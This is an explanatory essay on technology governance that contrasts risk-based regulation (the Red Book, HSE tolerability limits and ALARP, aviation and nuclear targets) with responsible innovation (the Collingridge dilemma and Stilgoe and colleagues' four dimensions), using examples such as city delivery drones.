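# Responsible Innovation and Risk-Based Governance: Two Ways of Framing Emerging Technology

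## Two ways of governing a new technology

Risk-based governance and responsible innovation are two approaches to governing an emerging technology, whose uses and effects are too unsettled for experience to give much guidance. Under risk-based governance, regulators estimate how severe and how probable the technology's harms could be, and they permit it if the result falls below a limit they regard as acceptable. Advocates of responsible innovation treat the technology as a social choice. They want researchers, funders and the public to discuss what it is for, who will gain from it and what remains unknown about it, while there is still time to change it.

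Much of the disagreement is about framing, the choice of which questions about a technology count. A committee that meets to decide whether a machine is safe has already set aside the question of whether anybody needs it, often without noticing.

### A city and its delivery drones

Suppose a company asks a city for a licence to deliver parcels by drone. A machine of several kilograms flying above a street is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The drone is equally hazardous over a lake and a market square, but it poses much of a risk only over the square, where it is more likely to hit someone.

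Regulators distinguish risk assessment, which is estimating a risk, from risk management, which is deciding whether to accept, reduce or refuse it. Evidence about crashes can answer most questions of assessment, but it cannot determine how many injuries a council should tolerate.

The city's risk assessor would ask how often these drones crash, how many people they injure per flight, and what rate of injury the city will accept. If one flight in 100,000 ends in a crash and one crash in fifty injures somebody, there will be one injury for every five million flights on average. The company plans 500,000 flights a year, so the assessor would expect one injury a decade. If the council's limit is one injury every five years, the company gets its licence, on the condition that it makes its drones safer, perhaps with parachutes, before it exceeds a million flights a year, the number at which it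 would reach the limit. A careful assessor would also count the injuries from the vans that the drones replace, and might find that the drones make the city safer.

A responsible innovation panel, on which residents, couriers and shopkeepers sit alongside engineers, would instead ask who wants the service and what for, who bears the noise, what the service displaces, and what the panel itself might have missed. Its members could find that most customers live on the hill while the drones fly over the low ground beside the depot, that the drones would take work from bicycle couriers, and that residents who would gladly hear a drone carrying insulin object to one carrying noodles. A lower crash rate would not address any of these concerns. The panel might recommend a one-year trial, for medicines only, on routes that the people underneath have helped to choose.

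Either body could also fail. The panel could spend a year discussing purposes without learning that the batteries fail in frost, and even if the assessor published an accurate injury rate, the people in the flats could be as angry as before.

The assessor's calculation also depends on a good record of past flights, and emerging technologies seldom have a comparable record. Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, uses the word *incertitude* for all incomplete knowledge and divides it into four kinds. *Risk*, in this narrower sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, as the assessor did with crashes. *Uncertainty* means that they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, as would happen if the company introduced a new model with only a few hundred flights behind it. *Ambiguity* means that people disagree about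 which outcomes matter, how to describe them or how to value them, as when council members argue over whether a buzz above a garden counts as harm. *Ignorance* means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes.

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific proof is no reason to delay measures against a serious harm. A council that followed it might close the airspace over a heron colony before any biologist had shown that flights would drive the birds away.

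### The dilemma of control

The city could wait for the record to build up, but by then the technology may be harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as the dilemma of control or the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

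Collingridge's own example was the car. According to Croy's (1996) *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, anyone could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to list, but so many other technologies have grown up around the car that changing it means changing them too. The drone city would face the same difficulty. In the first month, it can move a flight path by sending a letter. Ten years later, moving the path is harder because the company has built its depots, developers have put landing pads on new blocks, and the couriers have found other work.

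Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, and so turned to the other half of the problem, rigidity. The advice was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and distrusting projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge traced these traits through nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

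Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to pay for. That depends on how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody knows. In 1908, no one could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy therefore asks only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. The objection defeats the claim that people can judge flexibility without a forecast. It is weaker against the everyday version of the advice, since a council needs no forecast to see that a one-year licence is easier to withdraw than a twenty-year one. But the council would have to guess about the future to decide whether the shorter licence is worth the investment it scares away.

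Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the historical record to answer Collingridge in a way that supports governing by risk. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he points out that a new technology does not always bring new kinds of harm, writing that "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A factory may be novel, but its smoke and waste behave in ways that chemists already understand, and regulators already have the tools to limit them. The controls did arrive, though often late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to govern because severe accidents are rare and have tangled causes. Parson argues that strong control made up for weak knowledge in these fields, because a fairly small number of competent organisations could build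 several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training.

Parson acknowledges the limits of this answer. Regulators struggled when the mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered, as with chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in wide use when chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. They also struggle when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones, or when one name covers a loose set of different techniques, as Parson says of artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms. On this account, falling drones are easier to regulate than the gradual disappearance of couriers and corner shops.

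For the hard cases, Parson wants regulators to step in earlier and on thinner evidence, with the power to tighten or loosen controls as they learn. More of that power would go to technical bodies. Parson concedes that this would shift authority from democratic processes towards technocratic ones. Advocates of responsible innovation would not accept that shift, because they think the public most needs a part in the early decisions.

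Advocates of responsible innovation respond to Collingridge's dilemma by moving the discussion earlier, or "upstream", before money and reputations depend on one design. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) name four dimensions of the practice: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They worked these out partly through a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Anticipation and responsiveness bear directly on the dilemma. Anticipation means exploring a range of possible futures without predicting one, so it does not need the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Responsiveness, the capacity to change direction as values and circumstances change, is close to Collingridge's ease of correction.

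Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to responsible innovation but doubt how well it works. They find that writers on the subject often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom take up his remedies or his underlying worry about incumbent interests and the experts who serve them. Public engagement exercises have often been marginal, with the important decisions made elsewhere, sometimes at an even earlier stage. A panel that meets after the council has promised the company its depot, for example, comes too late to be useful.

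Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, add a difficulty that has little to do with timing. Different publics have different needs and values, and somebody has to shape an innovation so that it serves them. Even if the city could foresee every consequence of the drones, the people on the hill and the people in the flats could still want different things.

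### From the 1970s to frontier AI

Both approaches developed in response to the technologies of the post-war decades. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, describe risk assessment, risk management and technology assessment as the conventional approach, which developed alongside ethical review of research in the second half of the twentieth century. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 established an office to advise Congress on new technologies. According to Parson, civilian nuclear power influenced thinking about risk management in the 1970s more than any other technology.

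In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to draw up rules for the new techniques of genetic modification. Parson considers the episode an apparent success, with reservations. Scientists paused the experiments, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory safety rules. The catastrophe that some had feared did not happen, though Parson allows that this may have been luck. Stilgoe and Guston report that scholars of science and technology take a much less favourable view. In that view, the biologists treated the matter as one of health and safety and ignored the political economy of the new techniques, which left scientists and policymakers unprepared for the later fights over industrial biotechnology. Both judgements may well be correct, since the experiments could have been safe even if the public debate was too narrow.

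The language of responsibility entered science policy gradually. In the late 1980s, researchers began to study the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project alongside the science itself. In 2001 the US National Nanotechnology Initiative made "responsible development" one of its four strategic goals, and in 2002 Guston proposed that universities set up centres for responsible innovation. In Europe, public rejection of genetically modified crops gave officials their own reason to look beyond risk regulation.

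Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, write that the term in their title publicly entered European Union policy in May 2011, when Octavi Quintana, a senior research official at the European Commission, asked experts at a Brussels workshop to help define it. Quintana said that involving civil society early would "avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". Owen and colleagues distrust that motive. If officials consult people only to ease the way for a policy they have already chosen, they skip what the scholars consider the distinctive question of why anyone should pursue the innovation at all, who would benefit and how. The Commission later made responsible research and innovation a theme across Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the four dimensions.

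Risk-based governance took a new form in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to write parts of them into law. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for them.

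Risk-based governance and responsible innovation are ideal types, Max Weber's term for simplified models that sharpen a contrast, and real institutions mix them. The American nanotechnology programme funded work on environmental effects, as a risk regulator would, but it also brought social scientists into the research. Even Parson, who writes throughout as a student of risk management, wants assessors to speculate openly about how people might want to use a new capability, a question that would also suit the drone panel.

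## The case for governing by risk

A good part of the argument for estimating risks comes from the difficulties regulators have had controlling dangerous substances without doing so. In 1958 the US Congress barred every food additive that could cause cancer, at any dose, so the Food and Drug Administration had only to show that a substance was a hazard. In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, allowing officials to approve one that caused cancer if no residue of it remained in the meat. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) reports that this proved unworkable because chemists' improving methods eventually showed that no drug ever leaves an animal's tissues entirely. In the early 1970s, chemists using a sensitive method that the agency had not yet approved found diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, in beef liver.

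A rule that bans any trace of a substance in food becomes stricter whenever detection instruments improve, even if nobody is in more danger. To avoid this, a regulator has to ask how much of the substance people eat and how likely that amount is to harm them.

### Four steps, and a line between two jobs

The Council's report, which regulators call the Red Book, described how American agencies should answer that question. Congress had asked for it after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee that wrote it included members from universities, a chemical company and the car workers' union.

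The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Suppose a town finds an industrial solvent in its well.

- **Hazard identification** establishes whether the solvent can cause a particular illness at all. Say that rats developed liver tumours after drinking large amounts of it.
- **Dose-response assessment** relates the amount to the probability of illness. Assessors might draw a straight line from the rats' heavy doses down to zero, and conclude that a daily dose of one milligram per kilogram of body weight, kept up for a lifetime, gives a person one chance in 100 of cancer.
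- **Exposure assessment** measures how much people take in. An adult of 70 kilograms who drinks two litres a day, with 0.035 milligrams of solvent in each litre, takes in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.
- **Risk characterisation** combines these results and describes how uncertain they are. Here the extra risk is 0.001 times one in 100, or one in 100,000 over a lifetime. In a town of 50,000 people, that means half a case of cancer per generation.

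Most of the uncertainty comes from the straight line. If the body can clear small amounts of the solvent harmlessly, the true risk could be zero, and a study of rats given heavy doses cannot rule that out. The committee accepted that assessors must make such choices on policy as well as scientific grounds. It therefore wanted federal agencies to agree on guidelines that set a default choice for all chemicals, and to explain in writing the basis for each choice. An assessor could then depart from the straight line on good evidence, but could not use a lenient curve for one company's product and a strict one for another's without explanation.

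The committee also wanted agencies to keep assessment distinct from management, mainly for the sake of credibility. If assessors lower their estimate because a chemical is important to the economy, the official who reads the estimate no longer knows how dangerous the chemical is, and may then take the economy into account a second time. The committee thought that even the appearance of such influence would discredit the decision. But it rejected proposals to move the assessors into a separate organisation, because they need to talk to the managers and a separate body would respond to the managers more slowly. Reorganisation also would not supply missing data, which the committee considered the basic problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states that it still builds the Red Book's principles into its practice.

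### How regulators choose a limit

The assessment estimates the town's risk, but somebody still has to decide whether one in 100,000 is too high. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in *Science* that this decision be based on the risks people already accept. Starr compared the death rates of activities such as hunting, smoking, driving and flying with estimates of their benefits. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater in activities they chose than in those that others imposed on them. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

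People accept a much higher risk from smoking than from rail travel, and a railway that killed its regular passengers at the rate smoking kills smokers would close within days. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives figures of about 100,000 deaths a year from smoking in the UK and about 12 million smokers, or roughly one death a year for every 120 smokers.

A weakness of Starr's method is that people have not necessarily agreed to the deaths they put up with, and many may never have known the odds. Otway and Cohen (1975) comment on Starr's results in *Revealed Preferences* and mention the alternative of using surveys to ask people what risks they accept.

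Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, also compares industrial risks with everyday ones, but only as a guide. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is "tolerable", meaning that society will live with it for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE adds that not everyone will be content to bear a tolerable risk.

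For comparison, the yearly risk of dying in a road accident was about 1 in 16,800 in 1999, and the risk of dying by lightning was about 1 in 18.7 million. Someone living next to a plant that operates right at the public limit would therefore be more likely to be killed by the plant than in a road accident. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident in 1999/2000.

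HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. A single industrial site should not have an accident that kills 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years. The limit came from a political decision about Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE adopted that level as its standard. The general scheme began in 1988 as guidance for nuclear power stations, and HSE still relies on it.

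In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the goal comes to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Reactor accidents are too rare to measure such a rate directly, so engineers calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment. They trace what could follow from an initial fault, and work backwards from each failure to its possible causes. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and the main pump and its backup each fail once in every hundred attempts to start, the plant will lose power and both pumps once in 100,000 years on average. This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, and the accident would be far more likely if a single event, such as a flood, could disable both.

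### The record in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance limits how often an airliner may have a failure that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

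The limit applies to each possible failure separately, and the guidance to the European version of the rule explains how regulators arrived at it. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by systems in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowance equally among them.

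Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* credits risk management for the safety of aviation and nuclear power. It also finds that governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, whereas AI developers had stated no such tolerance when Campos and colleagues wrote. The numerical limit is not the only reason flying became safer, since airlines also gained better engines, better training and a habit of investigating every crash. But it did require manufacturers to look for combinations of faults before an aircraft carried anybody.

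The one-in-a-billion limit protects passengers only from failures that the manufacturer recognises as catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The limit therefore did not apply, and the software acted on readings from a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

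### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Most industrial risks in Britain fall between HSE's two lines, so the duty to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable matters more than the limits do. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died under a collapsing roadway. The employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and can refuse a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs more than it is worth.

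In most cases nobody does a calculation. HSE expects employers to follow established good practice, and assumes that those who agreed on the practice balanced cost and risk correctly. Calculation matters for large investments and for new technologies, which have no established good practice yet.

Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 residents to a yearly risk of death of 5 in 100,000. That is half the public limit and fifty times the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. On average, one resident will die every 20 years. For £200,000 a year, the company could install a safeguard that cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 a year, so the safeguard would prevent an average of one death every 25 years.

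To compare the two sides, the company needs a money value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives £2.264 million for a fatal injury in 2025 prices, with £1.694 million for the human loss and the rest for financial costs. At a round £2 million per death, the safeguard is worth £80,000 a year but costs 2.5 times that.

The company now has to decide whether 2.5 is grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, states that an operator may refuse a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". But HSE has no formula for the factor, and reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should determine it. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb from a 1987 public inquiry: a factor of 2 for low risks to the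 public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks to the public. The answer for the plant depends on which factor applies and how far the company trusts its own estimates.

| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Must install at a factor of 2? | Must install at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £80,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| HSE's exact value, £2.264 million | £90,560 | 2.2 | No | Yes |
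| Value doubled, as HSE did for cancer deaths in 2001 | £160,000 | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| True risk a fifth of the estimate, before and after | £16,000 | 12.5 | No | No |

Because the residents already bear half the risk that HSE calls unacceptable, an inspector would probably choose a factor well above 2.5 and tell the company to install the safeguard. The company's lawyer could reply that the safeguard costs £5 million for each death it prevents, that the risk estimate is cautious, and that the money would save more people elsewhere. The company could not plead lack of money, because HSE does not consider an operator's ability to pay. It also could not rely on the arithmetic alone, because HSE treats a cost-benefit analysis as only one of the considerations. The calculation narrows the argument to a few numbers that both sides can see, but somebody still has to judge whether the cost is grossly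 disproportionate to the benefit.

### Consistency, proportion and review

A regulator that measures every hazard in the same unit can tell when it is spending money badly. Suppose one safety rule prevents a death for every £1 million it costs, and another prevents one for every £20 million. Moving £20 million from the second rule to the first would save twenty people instead of one. In *Risk within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) thought Americans made this kind of mistake all the time: "We overreact to some risks and virtually ignore others." They thought people worry too much about traces of carcinogens, terrorism and frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little about cars and diet. For the same reason, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that departments use common values for preventing deaths. The government expects departments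 to do more about some hazards as a result, and less about others where the benefits do not justify the cost.

Deaths work as a common unit for comparing risks only if they are equivalent, and people do not fear all deaths equally. HSE concedes that people do not agree on how to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against a quicker one. A regulator can add such weights to the calculation, as HSE did for cancer, but people can dispute those weights too.

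Governing by risk also lets a regulator match its effort to the danger. In HSE's own examples, spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate, but spending it to spare five employees bruised knees is not. Similarly, for homes near chemical plants, HSE advises against significant developments where the yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and saves detailed scrutiny for the cases in between. Because the general duty prescribes a result and leaves the method to the employer, a company with a new and safer machine does not have to wait for Parliament to amend a rule that names the old one.

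A court can check such decisions. An employer who refused a safeguard has to show the computation, and a judge who knows nothing about chemical plants can ask where each number came from. Courts can hold regulators to the same standard. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, because the agency responsible had not shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour significant. The agency then estimated the risk and brought in the same limit in 1987. Defenders can point out that the final rule had solid evidence behind it. But the old limit stayed in force for those seven years, so the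 case for making regulators prove a risk first has to account for the harm done while they gather the proof.

Defenders also hope that limits will protect officials from panic and lobbying. After a disaster, people demand action against whatever caused it, and a minister who can point to a limit chosen in calmer times can resist more easily. A 1980 essay republished by the Cato Institute uses the name "General Custer Syndrome" for the habit of acting at once, at any cost, and thinking later. It argues that costly measures against small risks can themselves shorten lives, because life expectancy falls when living standards do. Uniform guidelines also help officials resist pressure from companies, since a manufacturer cannot easily ask for a special curve for its own chemical.

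This protection is partial, because a company that loses a dispute over one chemical can still lobby over the guidelines for all of them, where fewer people are watching. HSE takes account of what it calls societal concerns, and says that these often do more than the numerical limits to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. The British system therefore gives no support to the view that regulators should ignore public fear altogether.

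### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The usual alternative to weighing risks is to forbid whatever might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that this rule, applied consistently, would forbid every option, because each one, including leaving things as they are, carries some risk of serious harm. If a government bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. If it keeps a new medicine off the market until every doubt is gone, patients the medicine would have saved may die.

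Sunstein argues that people rarely notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They fear the dangers that come easily to mind and the loss of what they already have, and they tend to trust nature more than human inventions. A precautionary rule seems to give clear guidance only when people overlook the other risks. Sunstein wants regulators to consider the risks on all sides.

The objection works only against the strong form of the principle, which puts the whole burden of proof on the new technology. Sunstein accepts the milder form, which only rules out a lack of full proof as an excuse for delaying precautions, and HSE considers its own procedures consistent with it. Few regulators apply the strong form literally, so a defender of precaution can fairly reply that Sunstein has refuted a position few people hold. The demand to count the harms of refusal still stands, and a council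 that turns down medical drones could easily forget those harms.

Risk regulators do not always meet that demand themselves. A railway that raises its fares to pay for better signals may drive some passengers into their cars, where they are more likely to die. HSE does not require the railway to consider this, because the railway cannot control or predict how people will travel. HSE considers this a question for the government, so it can go unanswered if no minister takes it up.

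### Averages and the values behind them

A risk figure can be correct and still mislead. Between 1994 and 1999, HSE put the yearly risk of dying from the use of gas in Britain, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, at 1 in 1,510,000. That is below the threshold for a broadly acceptable risk, so a regulator relying on this figure alone would have taken no further action. But the figure was an average over the whole population, and some tenants, many of them young, were in much greater danger because their landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks on gas heating. HSE does not say how much greater, but if all the deaths had occurred among one per cent of the population, those people would have faced a yearly risk of about 1 in 15,000, well inside the region where the law requires action.

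HSE did prosecute landlords and direct publicity at them, and it wrote that public concern had overridden the average risk figures. Defenders of risk-based governance can take some comfort from this, because the remedy was to ask a better question about risk, namely who bears it. But the average did not prompt that question, since people noticed that the deaths were unfair before anyone had calculated how the risk was distributed.

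The choice to average over everybody was a value judgement, and critics of risk-based governance charge that its limits are full of such judgements presented as arithmetic. Defenders reply that they state their judgements openly, and the documents largely support them. HSE writes that the boundaries between its regions come from deliberation and negotiation and reflect the preferences of the people involved. It names Canvey Island as the origin of its limit for large accidents, and the aviation guidance describes the hundred failures as an arbitrary assumption. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at £1 million, reasoning that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they spend £1 million and can expect one fewer death among them. Someone who thinks £10 is too little can challenge that figure directly, which is much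 harder to do when a committee decides case by case on the mood of the meeting.

The reply is convincing for the limits and the money values, which HSE publishes. It is less convincing for choices made within the assessment, such as the straight line through the rat data or Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots react. For this reason, the Red Book committee wanted such choices put in writing, but outsiders can challenge them only if they have the expertise to find them. The approach also assumes that analysts can put a reasonable probability on each harm, which critics dispute, especially for new technologies.

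The calculation leaves out some judgements entirely. HSE's scheme tolerates a risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs, cheap goods and electricity, but the calculation for the plant compares only the cost of the safeguard with the deaths it prevents. Residents who think the plant's product is worthless, or that the plant should have been built elsewhere, could dispute every figure in the table and still have no chance to raise that objection.

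## The case for responsible innovation

The case for responsible innovation starts from the problem that a new technology may have no record of harm from which to calculate its risks. This would trouble even a regulator who cared only about safety. Advocates also want to hear from residents who think a plant should never have been built. Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe set out the argument in their papers of 2012 and 2013, and in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, a 2013 book chapter they wrote with three colleagues at American universities.

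### Why regulators arrive late

Regulators usually need evidence of harm before they can restrict a product. The benzene dispute took seven years, even though benzene was a familiar chemical with a long record of making workers ill. An emerging technology has no such record. In *Making Responsible Innovation Matter*, Raman (2014) describes the usual sequence, in which scientists assess a product's hazards and regulators act if the science warrants it, sometimes only after the product has gone on sale and done unforeseen damage. By then, as Collingridge warned, the product is hard to dislodge.

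In the meantime, nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. The inventor has broken no rule, the funder has paid for sound science, and the regulator has no grounds to act. Owen and colleagues call this "organised irresponsibility", a phrase from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Courts and critics judge innovators in hindsight by what they could reasonably have foreseen, and with an unprecedented technology that may be very little. Innovators are then left to what philosophers call "moral luck", in which people are praised or blamed for results they did not control. For example, two chemists could each release a new refrigerant after equally careful tests, and only one of the refrigerants might turn out to damage the ozone layer.

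Owen and colleagues argue that responsibility should be forward-looking. Since nobody can guarantee a good result, they would judge innovators by whether they look for problems, listen to other people and change course. Stilgoe and Guston give the short definition that came out of this work: "care for the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". Because this stewardship is collective, funders, companies and ministers share the duty.

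The chapter *Responsible Research and Innovation as a governance paradigm* contrasts responsible innovation with three older approaches. Under the first, whoever was at fault pays. Under the second, society accepts some risk and compensates the people who are hurt. The third is precaution. All three deal with actual or suspected harm. Responsible innovation would also make people answerable for the direction of their work when nobody suspects any harm.

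Regulators can close part of the gap without any of this. Aviation authorities certify airliners without waiting for crashes. Assessors can also use evidence from elsewhere, since, as Parson observes, new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. But certification works in aviation because everybody agrees on what a crash is and engineers know how to look for its causes. It is hard to think of a test that a regulator could have set in 2007 for the effect of smartphones on teenagers' sleep.

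### What the technology is for

People also argue about issues other than safety. Stilgoe and Guston mention the Dutch plan to install smart energy meters, which the authorities abandoned because they had recognised the public's privacy concerns too late. Frequent meter readings can reveal when a household gets up and when it is away. Correctly certifying the meters as electrically safe would have made no difference to the dispute.

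A broad risk assessment could include harms such as a loss of privacy. Owen and colleagues go further, because people also disagree about what innovation should aim to do. In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why the United States could put a man on the moon but could not solve problems such as child illiteracy and drug addiction. Estimating the risks of rockets does not help answer that question. Owen and colleagues want the public to discuss, from the outset, what it would like innovation to do as well as what it fears. They call this governing the purposes of research.

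The democratic argument for responsible innovation comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1977 that technology "in a true sense is legislation". The car changed where people could live and who could safely cross a street at least as much as any Act of Parliament did, yet nobody voted on it. Winner reasoned that if technologies bind people as laws do, they need something like the public participation that makes laws legitimate. The analogy is strong for roads, power grids and other systems that nobody can opt out of, but much weaker for products such as a new kettle, which people can choose not to buy.

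For these reasons, advocates would first ask what a technology is for and who benefits from it, rather than start with its risks. Raman thinks people have often failed to ask what other ways of innovating could serve the same purpose.

René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the European Commission, gave responsible innovation its best-known definition in a paper circulated in 2011. He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society "become mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making innovation and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

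Von Schomberg and Owen's group agree about the process but disagree about its goals. Von Schomberg takes the "right impacts" of research from the values in the European Union's founding treaties, including economic growth, jobs, environmental quality and sustainable development. Owen and colleagues treat the choice of impacts as a political question for the participants to debate. The disagreement persists, and von Schomberg (2013) acknowledged in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* that the concept had no agreed definition.

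### The four dimensions

Each of the four dimensions that Stilgoe and colleagues named is meant to make up for something that risk assessors tend to leave out.

**Anticipation** adds to the list of harms that assessors consider. They need to know what might go wrong before they can estimate how likely it is, and they normally learn this from experience. Where experience is thin, researchers can use scenarios, foresight exercises and "what if" questions, including questions about futures other than the one promoters promise. Owen tried a version of this in 2009, in a British funding call on nanotechnology for carbon capture. Applicants had to identify the social, environmental and ethical concerns their project might raise, assess the risks qualitatively, and name who would manage them. According to the University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study written to demonstrate the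 influence of Owen's research, no applicant to that funder had ever faced such a formal requirement.

Researchers can foresee a technology's problems without being able to prevent them. Raman studied the history of bioenergy, the use of crops and other plant matter as fuel, and found that the researchers promoting it had widely discussed the problems that critics now raise, such as changes in land use and the spread of monocultures. But they had no power over how governments and companies later developed it.

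**Reflexivity** means examining one's own assumptions, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would correct the 737 MAX's software within seconds. Researchers and funders who practise it also examine their motives, the limits of their knowledge, and how they have framed the problem. People seldom notice their own assumptions without help, so some projects bring in outsiders. Erik Fisher and others placed social scientists and humanities scholars in nanoscience laboratories, which led the researchers there to reflect on their work and adjust it as they went.

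**Inclusion** means involving the public. One reason to do so is democratic, because a limit such as HSE's depends on a judgement about what is tolerable, and a chemist has no more authority on that than a bus driver. Owen and colleagues distinguish this from a practical reason, which is that outsiders know things that experts do not. The Alzheimer's Society in Britain, for instance, had a network of some 200 carers and people with dementia who helped set its research priorities and sat on the panels that awarded its grants. Such people know things a laboratory scientist may not, such as which symptoms make daily life hardest.

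**Responsiveness** means keeping an innovation's design, pace and even aim open to change. A risk regulator, by contrast, usually receives a finished design and approves it, refuses it or demands a safeguard. Owen and colleagues consider responsiveness the main contribution of responsible innovation and admit that the rest is old. Citizens' juries and other public consultations on science had multiplied for decades, but policymakers had too often ignored them. The remedy is to tie the discussion to a decision that somebody has to take, so that innovation "looks different in response".

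### A balloon, a hose and two baths of water

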